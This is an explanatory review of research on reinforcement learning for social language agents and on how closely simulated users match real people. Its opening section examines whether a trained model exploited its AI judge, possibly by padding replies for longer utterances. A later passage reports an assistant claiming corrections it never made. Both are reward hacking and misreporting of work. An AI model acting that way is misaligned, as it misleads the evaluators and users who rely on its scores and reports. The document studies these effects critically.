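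### Did the model exploit its judge?

Yu and colleagues say their gains do not come from reward hacking, which for a conversational model means exploiting the simulator. They first tested the model with five partners on the hard scenarios, keeping GPT-4o as judge.

| Partner | Goal score after imitation | Goal score after SOTOPIA-RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
| Imitation-trained model | 6.76 | 7.75 | 0.99 |
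| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 7.64 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 6.38 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.71 | 0.17 |

The model improved with every partner, but much less with DeepSeek and Claude, though with Claude its average over all seven dimensions fell from 3.35 to 3.24. The researchers then kept the partner the same and used five different judges, and the gains ranged from 0.86 to 1.49.

These tests make it unlikely that the whole gain came from a quirk of one partner or of GPT-4o as judge. All five judges are language models, though, so the tests can't rule out a preference they share, possibly for long replies. The average utterance grew from 37 words after imitation to 77 after SOTOPIA-RL, and conversations grew from about 14 turns to nearly 20, the usual limit. Yu and colleagues treat this as a sign of richer engagement. The people who played SOTOPIA's hard tasks said far less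 per turn.

Four members of the research team also rated transcripts without knowing which method had produced them. Each method had 28 transcripts, and two people read each one.

| Training | GPT-4o's goal score | People's goal score |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| SOTOPIA-RL, goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| SOTOPIA-RL, full reward | 7.81 | 5.89 |

The full method scored 0.97 higher than SOTOPIA-π when GPT-4o was the judge and 0.48 higher when people were. Most of the gain in people's ratings came from the first step, which rewards individual utterances for their part in reaching the goal. It raised people's ratings by 0.39 and GPT-4o's by 0.37. The second step, which adds relationship and knowledge to the reward, raised GPT-4o's ratings by 0.60 but people's by only 0.09.

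The human ratings therefore support the claim that the model got better at pursuing its goals, but they give little evidence that the three-part reward helped, though it looked like the larger improvement in GPT-4o's scores. With 28 transcripts per method, the difference of 0.09 could easily be chance, and a larger real difference could easily have been missed. GPT-4o's averages also come from the full hard test, not just the transcripts that people read. The gap between the human ratings and GPT-4o's scores is a warning sign but does not prove exploitation.

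The three-part reward also made the model worse at keeping secrets. Across all the scenarios, its average score for secrets fell from −0.09 after imitation training to −0.61, on a scale that goes down to −10. Leaving secrets out of the reward does not fully explain the drop, because the score barely fell for models trained on goal, relationship or knowledge alone. Longer utterances may have given the model more chances to reveal something, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

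The model did about as well as the imitation-trained model, or better, on tests involving toxic text and questions of everyday morality. Those tests don't cover manipulation or deception over a conversation, which the paper lists among the risks that current tests may miss.

### Learning how much to think

The SOTOPIA-RL model answers without reasoning first. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) trains models to decide how much reasoning each turn needs. Before it speaks, the model chooses one of four modes: answer at once, consider what the other person wants, work out a strategy from the conversation history and its goal, or imagine how several strategies would play out.

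The model first learns the four modes by imitation, then trains with adaptive mode policy optimization (AMPO), which builds on GRPO. AMPO adds a second advantage that compares the modes with each other. If the modes earn different rewards, it favors the one with the higher average. If every utterance in the group earns the same reward, it favors the mode that used less text. With ordinary GRPO, the model came to use the most elaborate mode almost all the time, whereas with AMPO it did most of its elaborate reasoning in the first few turns and often answered immediately near the end.

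In early trials, the model's answers grew longer but its strategy did not improve, so Wang, Li and colleagues added a penalty for length. When they later removed the penalty from AMPO, average output rose from 647 to 1,617 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn, while the goal score on the hard tasks fell from 7.85 to 7.56. SOTOPIA-RL had no length penalty, so some of its extra length may also have been padding.

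AMPO's best model, based on Llama 3.1-8B, scored 7.68 on the hard tasks with GPT-4o as partner, compared with 7.14 for imitation of the four modes alone and 7.30 for ordinary GRPO. When three annotators compared pairs of conversations, they preferred AMPO's to those of the other training methods for goal completion, relationship and material benefit. Their preferences support the finding that AMPO did better, but pairwise comparisons don't show how large the improvement was on SOTOPIA's scale.

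The researchers also tested the Qwen2.5-7B version on a buying-and-selling game outside SOTOPIA. Its average profit rose from 11.90 before any of this training to 17.94 with AMPO. Ordinary GRPO reached 16.75, so most of the gain did not depend on AMPO's way of choosing modes.

### Taking the rest of the conversation into account

SOTOPIA-RL and AMPO both train one turn at a time. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* criticizes SOTOPIA-RL for this. Several newer methods give more weight to how a remark affects the rest of the conversation.

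In SAVOIR, Feng and colleagues introduced a different way to assign credit to utterances. The method keeps some of a character's utterances, along with the partner's replies to them, and removes the rest. It then simulates how the conversation would continue and scores the result. By trying many combinations, it estimates how much each utterance adds to the score. Wu and colleagues similarly scored an assistant's replies by simulating what would follow.

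The final credit is a Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with a character who makes three remarks, which can join the conversation in six possible orders. The second remark adds 1.2 points in the two orders where it joins first. It adds 0.8 after the first remark alone, 1.0 after the third alone, and 0.6 in the two orders where it joins last. Its credit is the average:

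(1.2 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 6 = 0.9

Longer conversations have too many combinations to try them all. SAVOIR samples up to 200 and plays each one forward twice.

The method scored 7.18 on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as partner. This was half a point higher than SOTOPIA-RL scored when the same team reran it, but almost the same as the score Yu and colleagues originally reported for SOTOPIA-RL.

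| Model on the hard scenarios | Goal score with GPT-4o as partner and judge |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.97 |
| SOTOPIA-RL (Qwen2.5-7B) | 7.17, or 6.68 in the rerun |
| SAVOIR (Qwen2.5-7B) | 7.18 |
| AMPO (Qwen2.5-7B) | 7.50 |
| AMPO (Llama 3.1-8B) | 7.68 |

Stronger partners are harder to persuade. SAVOIR scored 6.64 when its partner was Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 17.8% lower when its partner was Gemini 3 Pro. Five expert annotators rated its responses as more strategic than SOTOPIA-RL's (4.06 versus 3.41 on a five-point scale), but this rating doesn't measure how well it treats the other person.

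Feng and colleagues also present a case in which their reward model gives honesty a high score. A furniture seller admits that a dresser is missing a handle and says the loose handle comes with it. But the buyer has already read about the missing handle in the listing and mentioned it, so the seller loses nothing by admitting it. The case doesn't show whether the model would also score honesty highly when it might lose the seller a sale.

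Other researchers train on whole conversations. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), one model plays every character and learns from conversations of up to five turns, with GPT-5-Chat as judge. In *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model completes a conversation with a simulated partner before it learns from any turn, so the partner's reactions affect the training directly.

SocialRL scores every utterance on six qualities, including progress toward the goal and sensitivity to the other person. For each quality, a language model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria suited to that point in the conversation and checks whether the utterance meets them. The scoring gives more weight to rapport early on, to the goal in the middle, and to both equally at the end. The last turn also receives a reward based on the outcome.

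SocialRL replaces GRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method. GRPO's comparison is fair when all the utterances in a group answer the same situation. Whole conversations drift apart, and by the sixth turn one may be close to a deal while another has become a quarrel. PPO therefore trains a second network to estimate the future reward, V, from any point in a conversation. The basic signal for a turn is

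δ = reward for the turn + γ × V(after the turn) − V(before the turn),

where γ is the discount factor. If an apology earns only 0.1 but raises the expected future reward from 0.5 to 0.7, then with γ = 1 its δ is 0.1 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.3. The apology gets credit for rescuing the conversation, even though it starts from a bad position. With the same rewards and GPT-5.5 as partner, PPO achieved 9.9 percentage points more of the goals than GRPO did.

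Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested earlier methods on 259 new scenarios from the SOTOPIA-π collection. The table shows averages over four partners, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-5.5. All trained models are based on Qwen2.5-7B. Relationship scores are on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Model | Goals achieved | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 42.3% | 31.1 |
| Imitation | 47.4% | 29.2 |
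| SOTOPIA-RL | 48.6% | 26.0 |
| SocialRL | 52.3% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.5, no SOTOPIA training | 69.0% | 38.8 |

Here SOTOPIA-RL achieved goals only slightly better than imitation did, and it left relationships worse than the untrained model did. SocialRL improved both, but a much stronger general model did even better without this training.

A language model again assigned these scores. In a check of 100 conversations, they correlated with human ratings at 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships, much higher than GPT-4's correlations in 2023. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee that human raters would find gains of the same size. In the SOTOPIA-RL study, GPT-4o's scores correlated best with human ratings for the full method, at 0.87, but its average score also exceeded the human average by the most for that method.

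## Do simulated partners react as real people do?

Researchers have compared simulated partners with people mainly in customer service, everyday planning, math tutoring, writing help and surveys. In these settings, simulated partners tend to be more polite, more forthcoming and easier to please than people. They can still be useful for ranking assistants, and with some of them, tasks succeed about as often as they do with people. None of the comparisons follows a relationship over time.

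### The same 165 tasks with people and with models

Zhou and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using the customer-service test τ-bench. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and some facts. The researchers replaced the usual simulated customer with 451 US adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations.

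Then 31 language models played the same customers. The service agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so only the model playing the customer changed. Twenty-seven were role-play simulators, ordinary assistant models told to act as a user. Developers had trained the other four specifically to imitate users or sound more human.

After each conversation, the human participants also answered survey questions about whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, and whether they would use it again.

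### The User-Sim Index

The researchers combined their measurements in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the unweighted average of six scores. Four compare the behavior of simulated and human customers: communication style, disclosure of information, clarification, and reaction to errors. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds with each group on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares survey ratings.

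The behavior scores come from simple counts, such as the percentage of customer turns with three words or fewer. If M is the model's figure and H is the human one, their overlap is

overlap = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

Equal figures give 100. In the human conversations, 29.0% of customer turns were short, compared with 1.0% when GPT-4o played the customer:

100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0) ≈ 6.7

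GPT-4o was also polite in 49.0% of its turns, using words such as "please" or "thanks," while people were polite in 15.3%:

100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) ≈ 47.6

The two differences are similar in percentage points, but short turns score far worse because the formula depends on the ratio of the figures. Rare behaviors can therefore affect the index as much as common ones. Rates of 0.5% and 1.5% have an overlap of 50, as do rates of 20% and 60%. The formula also compares averages, so it can miss differences between individuals. If a few people were always polite and the rest never were, a simulator that made every customer polite at the group's average rate would still get a perfect score.

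The table shows the six scores for the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, and for GPT-4o. The human column shows how closely the groups of participants resembled each other.

| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Disclosure of information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
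| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 loses most of its points on style and survey ratings. GPT-4o scores poorly on style but does almost as well as people on task outcomes. The contrast is greater for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which matches human task outcomes as closely as the groups of people match each other but has an overall index of only 60.3. A simulator that doesn't talk much like a customer can therefore still give a fair estimate of how often an agent succeeds.

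More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored lower than the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The study didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, but its results give little reason to assume that they would be more realistic.

### How the simulated customers differed

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273." GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in a full sentence, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and later thanked the agent for handling the return. The person needed eight turns, compared with three for the simulated customer, partly because the agent at first failed to find the person's account.

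Simulated customers also tended to give more information at once than people did. UserLM-8B, a simulator fine-tuned on what real users wrote, included an average of 4.8 identifying details per turn, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people. An agent that receives all the details unprompted gets little practice working out what is missing.

Some simulators expressed doubt more often than people did, and others less often. GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6% of turns, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8B did so in only 3.0%, and it used words of certainty such as "definitely" in 10.6% of turns, compared with 1.0% for people. Making all simulators express more doubt would therefore bring UserLM-8B closer to the human rate but move GPT-4o further from it.

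The differences in how simulators and people react to errors matter most for social behavior. In one airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. The human participant replied curtly and twice repeated that the reservation was wrong. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologized, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add bags to the other booking. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its approach or suggested an alternative in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. Simulators also used less accusatory language than people did.

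These error figures measure reactions to mistakes only indirectly, because the researchers counted emotional words, accusations and changes of approach in all customer turns, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. They also chose the published transcripts to illustrate the patterns, so we can't tell from them how common each reaction is. Some simulators may react more realistically. *ConvApparel* reports that, in shopping conversations, a simulator trained only on good service adapted to poor service much as real users did.

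### Did realistic customers make the task harder?

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, with success rates as high as 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" because they volunteer information, tolerate mistakes and rarely get frustrated. The agent succeeded less often with the four specialized simulators than with people, but the researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions.

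The easy-mode explanation is plausible, but the study didn't vary these behaviors one at a time to see which affected success. The participants were also playing roles in which they had to read about someone else's order and remember what that person wanted, so they could fail by misreading the instructions. Real customers can also be confused about their orders, but they usually know what they want.

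*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 failed retail conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The customer alone was responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers, while the agent alone was responsible for 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. Human error therefore explains a good deal of the failure rate in role-played customer service, though real customers would also make some of these errors. A test with simulated customers mostly shows whether the agent carries out clear instructions correctly, and may miss how it copes with a customer who misunderstands something.

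Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 screen the human conversations for poor role-playing and careless survey answers. In a trial with 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. This screening may have removed some impatient or careless behavior common among real customers, which would make the human baseline a little too cooperative.

The participants all lived in the United States, and 89% spoke English as their main language. Each task had only three human conversations, all with the same agent. When the researchers retested five of the simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the simulators ranked in much the same order. But the researchers didn't repeat the human conversations with Gemini, and people might have behaved differently with it.

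### Rating the service

To test simulated evaluation separately, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the human participants' conversations and had it fill in the same survey. On a scale with three options, it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on average than the participants did. On the five-point question about using the agent again, its ratings were 0.83 points higher than theirs. But it rated the agent's task completion slightly lower than they did.

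A study of planning conversations, described below, supports the same conclusion. Simulated users rated the detail and practical usefulness of the advice at almost 2.0 out of 2. Outside raters who read the same conversations gave lower scores, and real users rated their own conversations lower still.

τ-bench's automatic success check doesn't have this favorable bias, but its results often differed from the participants' judgments. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as failures or only partial successes. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were nearly the same whether or not the conversation passed.

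The participants may have misjudged whether the agent succeeded. They couldn't see the database, so an agent could refund the wrong item and tell them it had refunded the right one. Later audits have found errors in some τ-bench tasks and their scoring. The scoring rule also passes both a completed booking and a refusal that company policy required, and it doesn't measure whether the agent treated the customer well.

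### Planning a trip or choosing a gift

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, studied conversations less structured than customer service, which has a fixed goal and a right answer. Users planned a trip, a meal, a gift or a way to learn a new skill. They collected 2,124 conversations with 146 people and 1,856 with simulated users assigned personal profiles. GPT-4o classified the behavior, and its labels matched manual checks at least 89% of the time.

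| Behavior | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Polite tone | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| Gave only positive feedback | 99.6% | 25.1% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 95.6% | 13.6% |
| Average length of a user's turn | 178 tokens | 37 tokens |
| Average number of turns | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Most real people gave no explicit feedback and just asked their next question or ended the conversation. An assistant trained with these simulated users would receive praise after almost any plan.

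Simulated and real users behaved similarly in some ways. Most users in both groups started with a broad plan and then asked about particular parts of it, though simulated users did this less often when choosing gifts. GPT-4o also rated almost all the assistant's advice as useful in both groups.

Real people talked with several kinds of assistant, including Claude and Gemini models, while simulated users talked only with GPT models. Real people also received a wider range of tasks. These differences could affect the number and length of turns, but they are unlikely to explain why almost every simulated user was polite and few real people were.

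Simulated users differ from people most consistently in politeness, while differences in message length vary across studies. In retail conversations, Seshadri and colleagues found politeness markers in 39.2% of simulated customers' turns and 19.9% of people's, but turns were similar in length. Shortening a simulator's messages therefore won't necessarily make it act like a person.

### Which people does a simulator resemble?

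An average across all users can hide large differences between groups. Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and recruited about 40 participants for most groups. Each participant attempted four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent.

The researchers chose the tasks using five trial runs with a simulated customer. They took three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 points, so the simulated average was 50% by design. The table shows the agent's success rates for two groups of US participants, White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

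| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The overall difference between the two groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 participants, so its figure is less certain. The study also can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Among younger participants, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, with no significant differences between countries.

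The simulated average of 50% looks almost perfect for speakers of Standard American English, but this is partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The researchers therefore also calculated the average gap at each difficulty level, ignoring its direction. Among all US participants, for example, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it never succeeded with the simulated customer. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. The average gap for these two levels is

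(|30.8 − 0| + |39.0 − 60|) / 2 = 25.9 percentage points.

Across all six levels, the gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Some of each gap would probably appear even with a perfectly realistic simulator, because a task that failed in all five trial runs may have failed by chance and would sometimes succeed if run again. But this can't explain the difference between the two groups, because both were compared with the same simulated results on the same tasks.

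The simulated customer didn't try to represent either group, but survey research suggests that telling it whom to play could create other problems. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found that simulated survey respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

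### Simulators with detailed user profiles

The most favorable evidence comes from tutoring and writing. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants. Participants chose a math problem to solve or a document to write, such as an email or a blog post, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

GPT-4o then played the user in the same kinds of task. In the basic version, it received the task and some background. Another version added a profile of a real participant, which could cover their knowledge of the subject, preferences for the document, writing habits and ways of giving feedback. A judge, also GPT-4o, rated the assistant in the simulated conversations.

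The researchers divided the results into 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and problem difficulty or document type, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how closely the rankings from human and simulated conversations agreed. Profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. The simulated conversations cost about 2% as much as the human ones.

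Profiles also made the simulated users sound more natural. In tutoring, their average message fell from 89.5 words to 23.5, much closer to the human average of 15.5. The most useful profile for tutoring covered only how the person interacted, such as how thoroughly they answered and whether they asked for clarification, while writing tasks needed the full profile.

These results are good enough to make simulators useful for comparing assistants, but they have limits. GPT-4o extracted each profile from a conversation the person had already had, so the results don't show how well a simulator would work for someone about whom little is known. Averaging conversations into 27 groups also hides differences between individuals. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point in 41.9% of cases.

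Simulators can also rank assistants much as people do while barely distinguishing between most of them. The researchers used their best simulators to test 18 assistants, including GPT-5. In the writing task, 17 of them received average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10, while Phi-3 Medium received 5.57. People had also rated most of the original nine assistants about equally for writing, apart from the Phi-3 models. Part of the correlation between simulated and human ratings may therefore come from identifying a clearly weak assistant.

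These rankings can succeed despite the behavioral gaps in τ-bench. If a simulated user is equally generous to every assistant, all the ratings will be too high but their order can still be right. The order may be all a developer needs to choose between two finished assistants, but training an assistant also requires a simulated user that reacts differently to good and bad replies.

### Can a model imitate one particular person?

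A profile may make a simulated user more like people in general without making it much like the person it describes. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this with surveys. They use "digital twin" to mean a language model given detailed information about a real person so that it can answer as that person would.

Their twins were GPT-4.1 with a participant's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic choices and background. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and compared 164 results, covering subjects from politics and privacy to job applications. They measured accuracy as

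accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale.

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. For each question, the researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
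|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The detailed information hardly improved accuracy over demographic facts alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. It did improve the correlation, though the correlation was still weak. Correlation can improve without accuracy because twins can rank people in the right order and still get their answers wrong. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are off by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows which person gave the higher answer.

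The twins also varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 results. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model told nothing about the person it represented than to that person's own answers.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared this kind of prediction with a simple alternative, which was to predict that each person would give the average answer of the other participants. The average was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets examined, including the one from Peng and colleagues, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on 100-point accuracy scales. It has an advantage, because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which the model doesn't see. But it contains nothing about the individual, so a high accuracy score doesn't prove that a twin has captured someone's personality.

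People's answers also change partly at random, which no model can predict. To measure this, Ahn and colleagues used a dataset in which participants answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Of the variation around the average answer, 61.2% was stable. The model's predictions explained only 5.3% of the variation, so most of the unexplained variation was stable and could in principle be predicted.

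Most of this stable variation was specific to individual questions. For example, a general description of someone's personality won't reveal that they like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. The model recovered about a tenth of these specific differences, while a person's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

Other twins, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews, have done better. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), they scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US opinion, compared with 0.74 for a model given only demographic facts. The scores measure accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. Interviews may therefore contain useful information that questionnaires miss, but Peng and colleagues point out that the data are not public and that it is unclear how much the interviews overlapped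 with the test questions.

The twins' answers correlated better with people's on questions about conflict and personality than on many other subjects, but the correlation was lower when one answer was more socially acceptable. The twins appeared to choose the acceptable answer more often than people did. Surveys can't show whether this also happens in conversation, but if it does, a simulated friend may be less likely than a real one to admit to resentment or jealousy.

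### Hurt, trust and change over weeks

None of these studies measured whether a simulated partner is hurt in the way a person would be. Zhou and colleagues counted words such as "frustrated" and "annoyed," but someone who takes offense may say "ok" and stop talking. When a friend says that half of an essay should be cut, the writer may thank them and then avoid showing them anything else. A simulated writer could give the same thanks but share the next essay as readily as before, and comparing the two conversations about the first essay would show no difference.

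The studies didn't measure forgiveness either. That would require someone to suffer a wrong that matters to them and then meet the other person again. The τ-bench participants had no money or travel plans at stake, and the agent's mistakes wasted only a little of their time.

The conversation studies come closest to measuring trust with the survey question about using the agent again, but participants answer it with a prediction after one conversation. Trust may grow slowly or disappear after a single broken promise. Participants in the study by Wang, Geng and colleagues had an average of 14.5 conversations each, but they were assigned assistants at random without being told which was which, so they couldn't knowingly build up a history with one of them.

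Dependence is even harder to detect from single conversations. A person who asks an assistant for reassurance every evening may be satisfied each time but gradually lose confidence in their own judgment or see less of their friends. High ratings would not reveal the problem and might make it harder to notice.

The repeated survey used by Ahn and colleagues covered several weeks, but it measured whether people's answers stayed the same, not how a relationship changed. Dou and colleagues list their study's restriction to single sessions as a limitation. To compare these slower reactions, researchers would need to follow people who have something at stake and keep returning to the same partner, then test whether simulated people change in similar ways.

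## Can simulated partners be made more realistic?

Researchers have made simulated partners more realistic, mainly by training them on messages that real people wrote. Even the best ones differ from people, and many react implausibly to an assistant unlike those in their training data. Most of the evidence comes from people using AI assistants for general chat, shopping and customer service, so we can infer little from it about simulated friends or relatives.

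### Why assistant models play users badly

In one recorded conversation, an English learner asked an assistant to correct some sentences. The assistant claimed to have added missing commas but hadn't. The learner thanked it and kept chatting. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash write the learner's next message instead, and all three questioned the corrections.

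Developers train assistants to be helpful, explicit and patient, but users often type as little as they can, leave out details and stop replying once they have what they need. They can also miss mistakes that a good assistant should notice. An assistant model playing a user has to act against its training to behave this way.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily models slip out of the user role. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, suggested an answer to its own question in 61% of 2,000 trials. It also hardly ever ended a conversation where the real user had.

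### Instructions to be difficult

The simplest way to make simulated users more realistic is to write better prompts for them. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) scripted four kinds of difficult behavior: asking for services the agent can't provide, wandering off the subject, showing impatience and sending incomplete messages. The simulated users still supplied everything the agent needed to finish the task, so its failures couldn't be due to missing information. Agents did considerably worse with these users than with cooperative ones. The method is therefore a good stress test, but it doesn't show how often real users act this way or what provokes them.

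Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the faults they had found in simulated τ-bench customers. They prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They then compared this prompt with the standard one on 50 tasks.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Improved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
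| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Turns containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns changing approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the customer less polite, as intended, but it also doubled the expressions of uncertainty, which had been at about the right level. Emotional language became rarer, even though the prompt asked for frustration. The test used one prompt and one model, so another prompt might work better. But it shows that correcting one behavior can make others less realistic.

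Prompts that describe a personality tend to produce caricatures. In *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026), a language model read real conversations and described each user's way of thinking, including how well they understood the system. A judge then rated how well conversations fitted these descriptions. The real users' conversations scored 0.72, while those of simulators prompted with the descriptions scored 0.90 and varied less. A model told that someone is impatient may make them impatient throughout, whereas real people don't display their typical traits in every conversation.

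### Learning from real users' messages

Naous, Laban and colleagues built a simulator, UserLM-8B, by fine-tuning a language model to produce the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's.

1. The researchers took 343,951 English conversations from WildChat.
2. GPT-4o summarized each user's goal in general terms, leaving out the details.
3. The model learned to predict each of the user's messages from this goal and the conversation so far.
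4. It also learned to produce an end marker after the assistant's last reply, because real users often leave without saying goodbye.

The goals had to be general because, in early trials, a simulator given every detail just repeated them, while one given no goal was hard to steer toward a particular task. The researchers started from a base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Starting from the assistant version gave worse predictions of what users wrote.

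UserLM-8B predicted real users' messages better than a Llama assistant of the same size, with a perplexity of 7.4 compared with 36.3. The messages came from PRISM, a separate collection of conversations. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or part of a word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

They also compared the simulators on six aspects of behavior:

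| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the user's role | 80.2% | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Kept to the original request when offered something else | 88.7% | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |
| Ended the conversation when the real user did (F1 score, maximum 100) | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Variety of wording in opening messages | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal | 9.7% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
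| Likelihood of human authorship, according to an AI detector | 0.0% | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |

UserLM-8B did better than both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all six measures. USP-8B, an earlier simulator fine-tuned on real conversations, did slightly better than UserLM-8B on the first two. The researchers also say that better assistants make worse simulators, but their evidence is mixed. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the first three measures and better on the other three. The larger of two Llama assistants also scored higher on three measures, though two of those differences were tiny.

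Skill as an assistant doesn't guarantee a realistic simulator, but Phan and colleagues' results suggest that a strong assistant can be one. They used RealUserSim, which tests how often simulated users match real ones in traits such as style, pacing and the flow of information. Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6 out of 100, compared with 44.4 for the small model Qwen3-8B.

Naous, Laban and colleagues then had simulated users ask GPT-4o for help with 65 math and programming tasks. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. The researchers consider the lower score more realistic. However, UserLM-8B left out more task information than GPT-4o did and often added requirements that weren't in the task. No people attempted these tasks, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from realistic vagueness and how much from errors a real user wouldn't make.

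### Staying in character

A simulator can write like a person but seem to become a different person halfway through. A simulated patient may say that she lives alone and later mention her husband in the next room. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured three kinds of consistency:

- Prompt-to-line consistency is whether each message fits the description of the character.
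- Line-to-line consistency is whether each message agrees with what the character said earlier.
- Question-and-answer consistency is whether the character keeps giving the same answers to questions about their background and beliefs.

The researchers used these measures as rewards to train simulated patients, students and social chat partners. The training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

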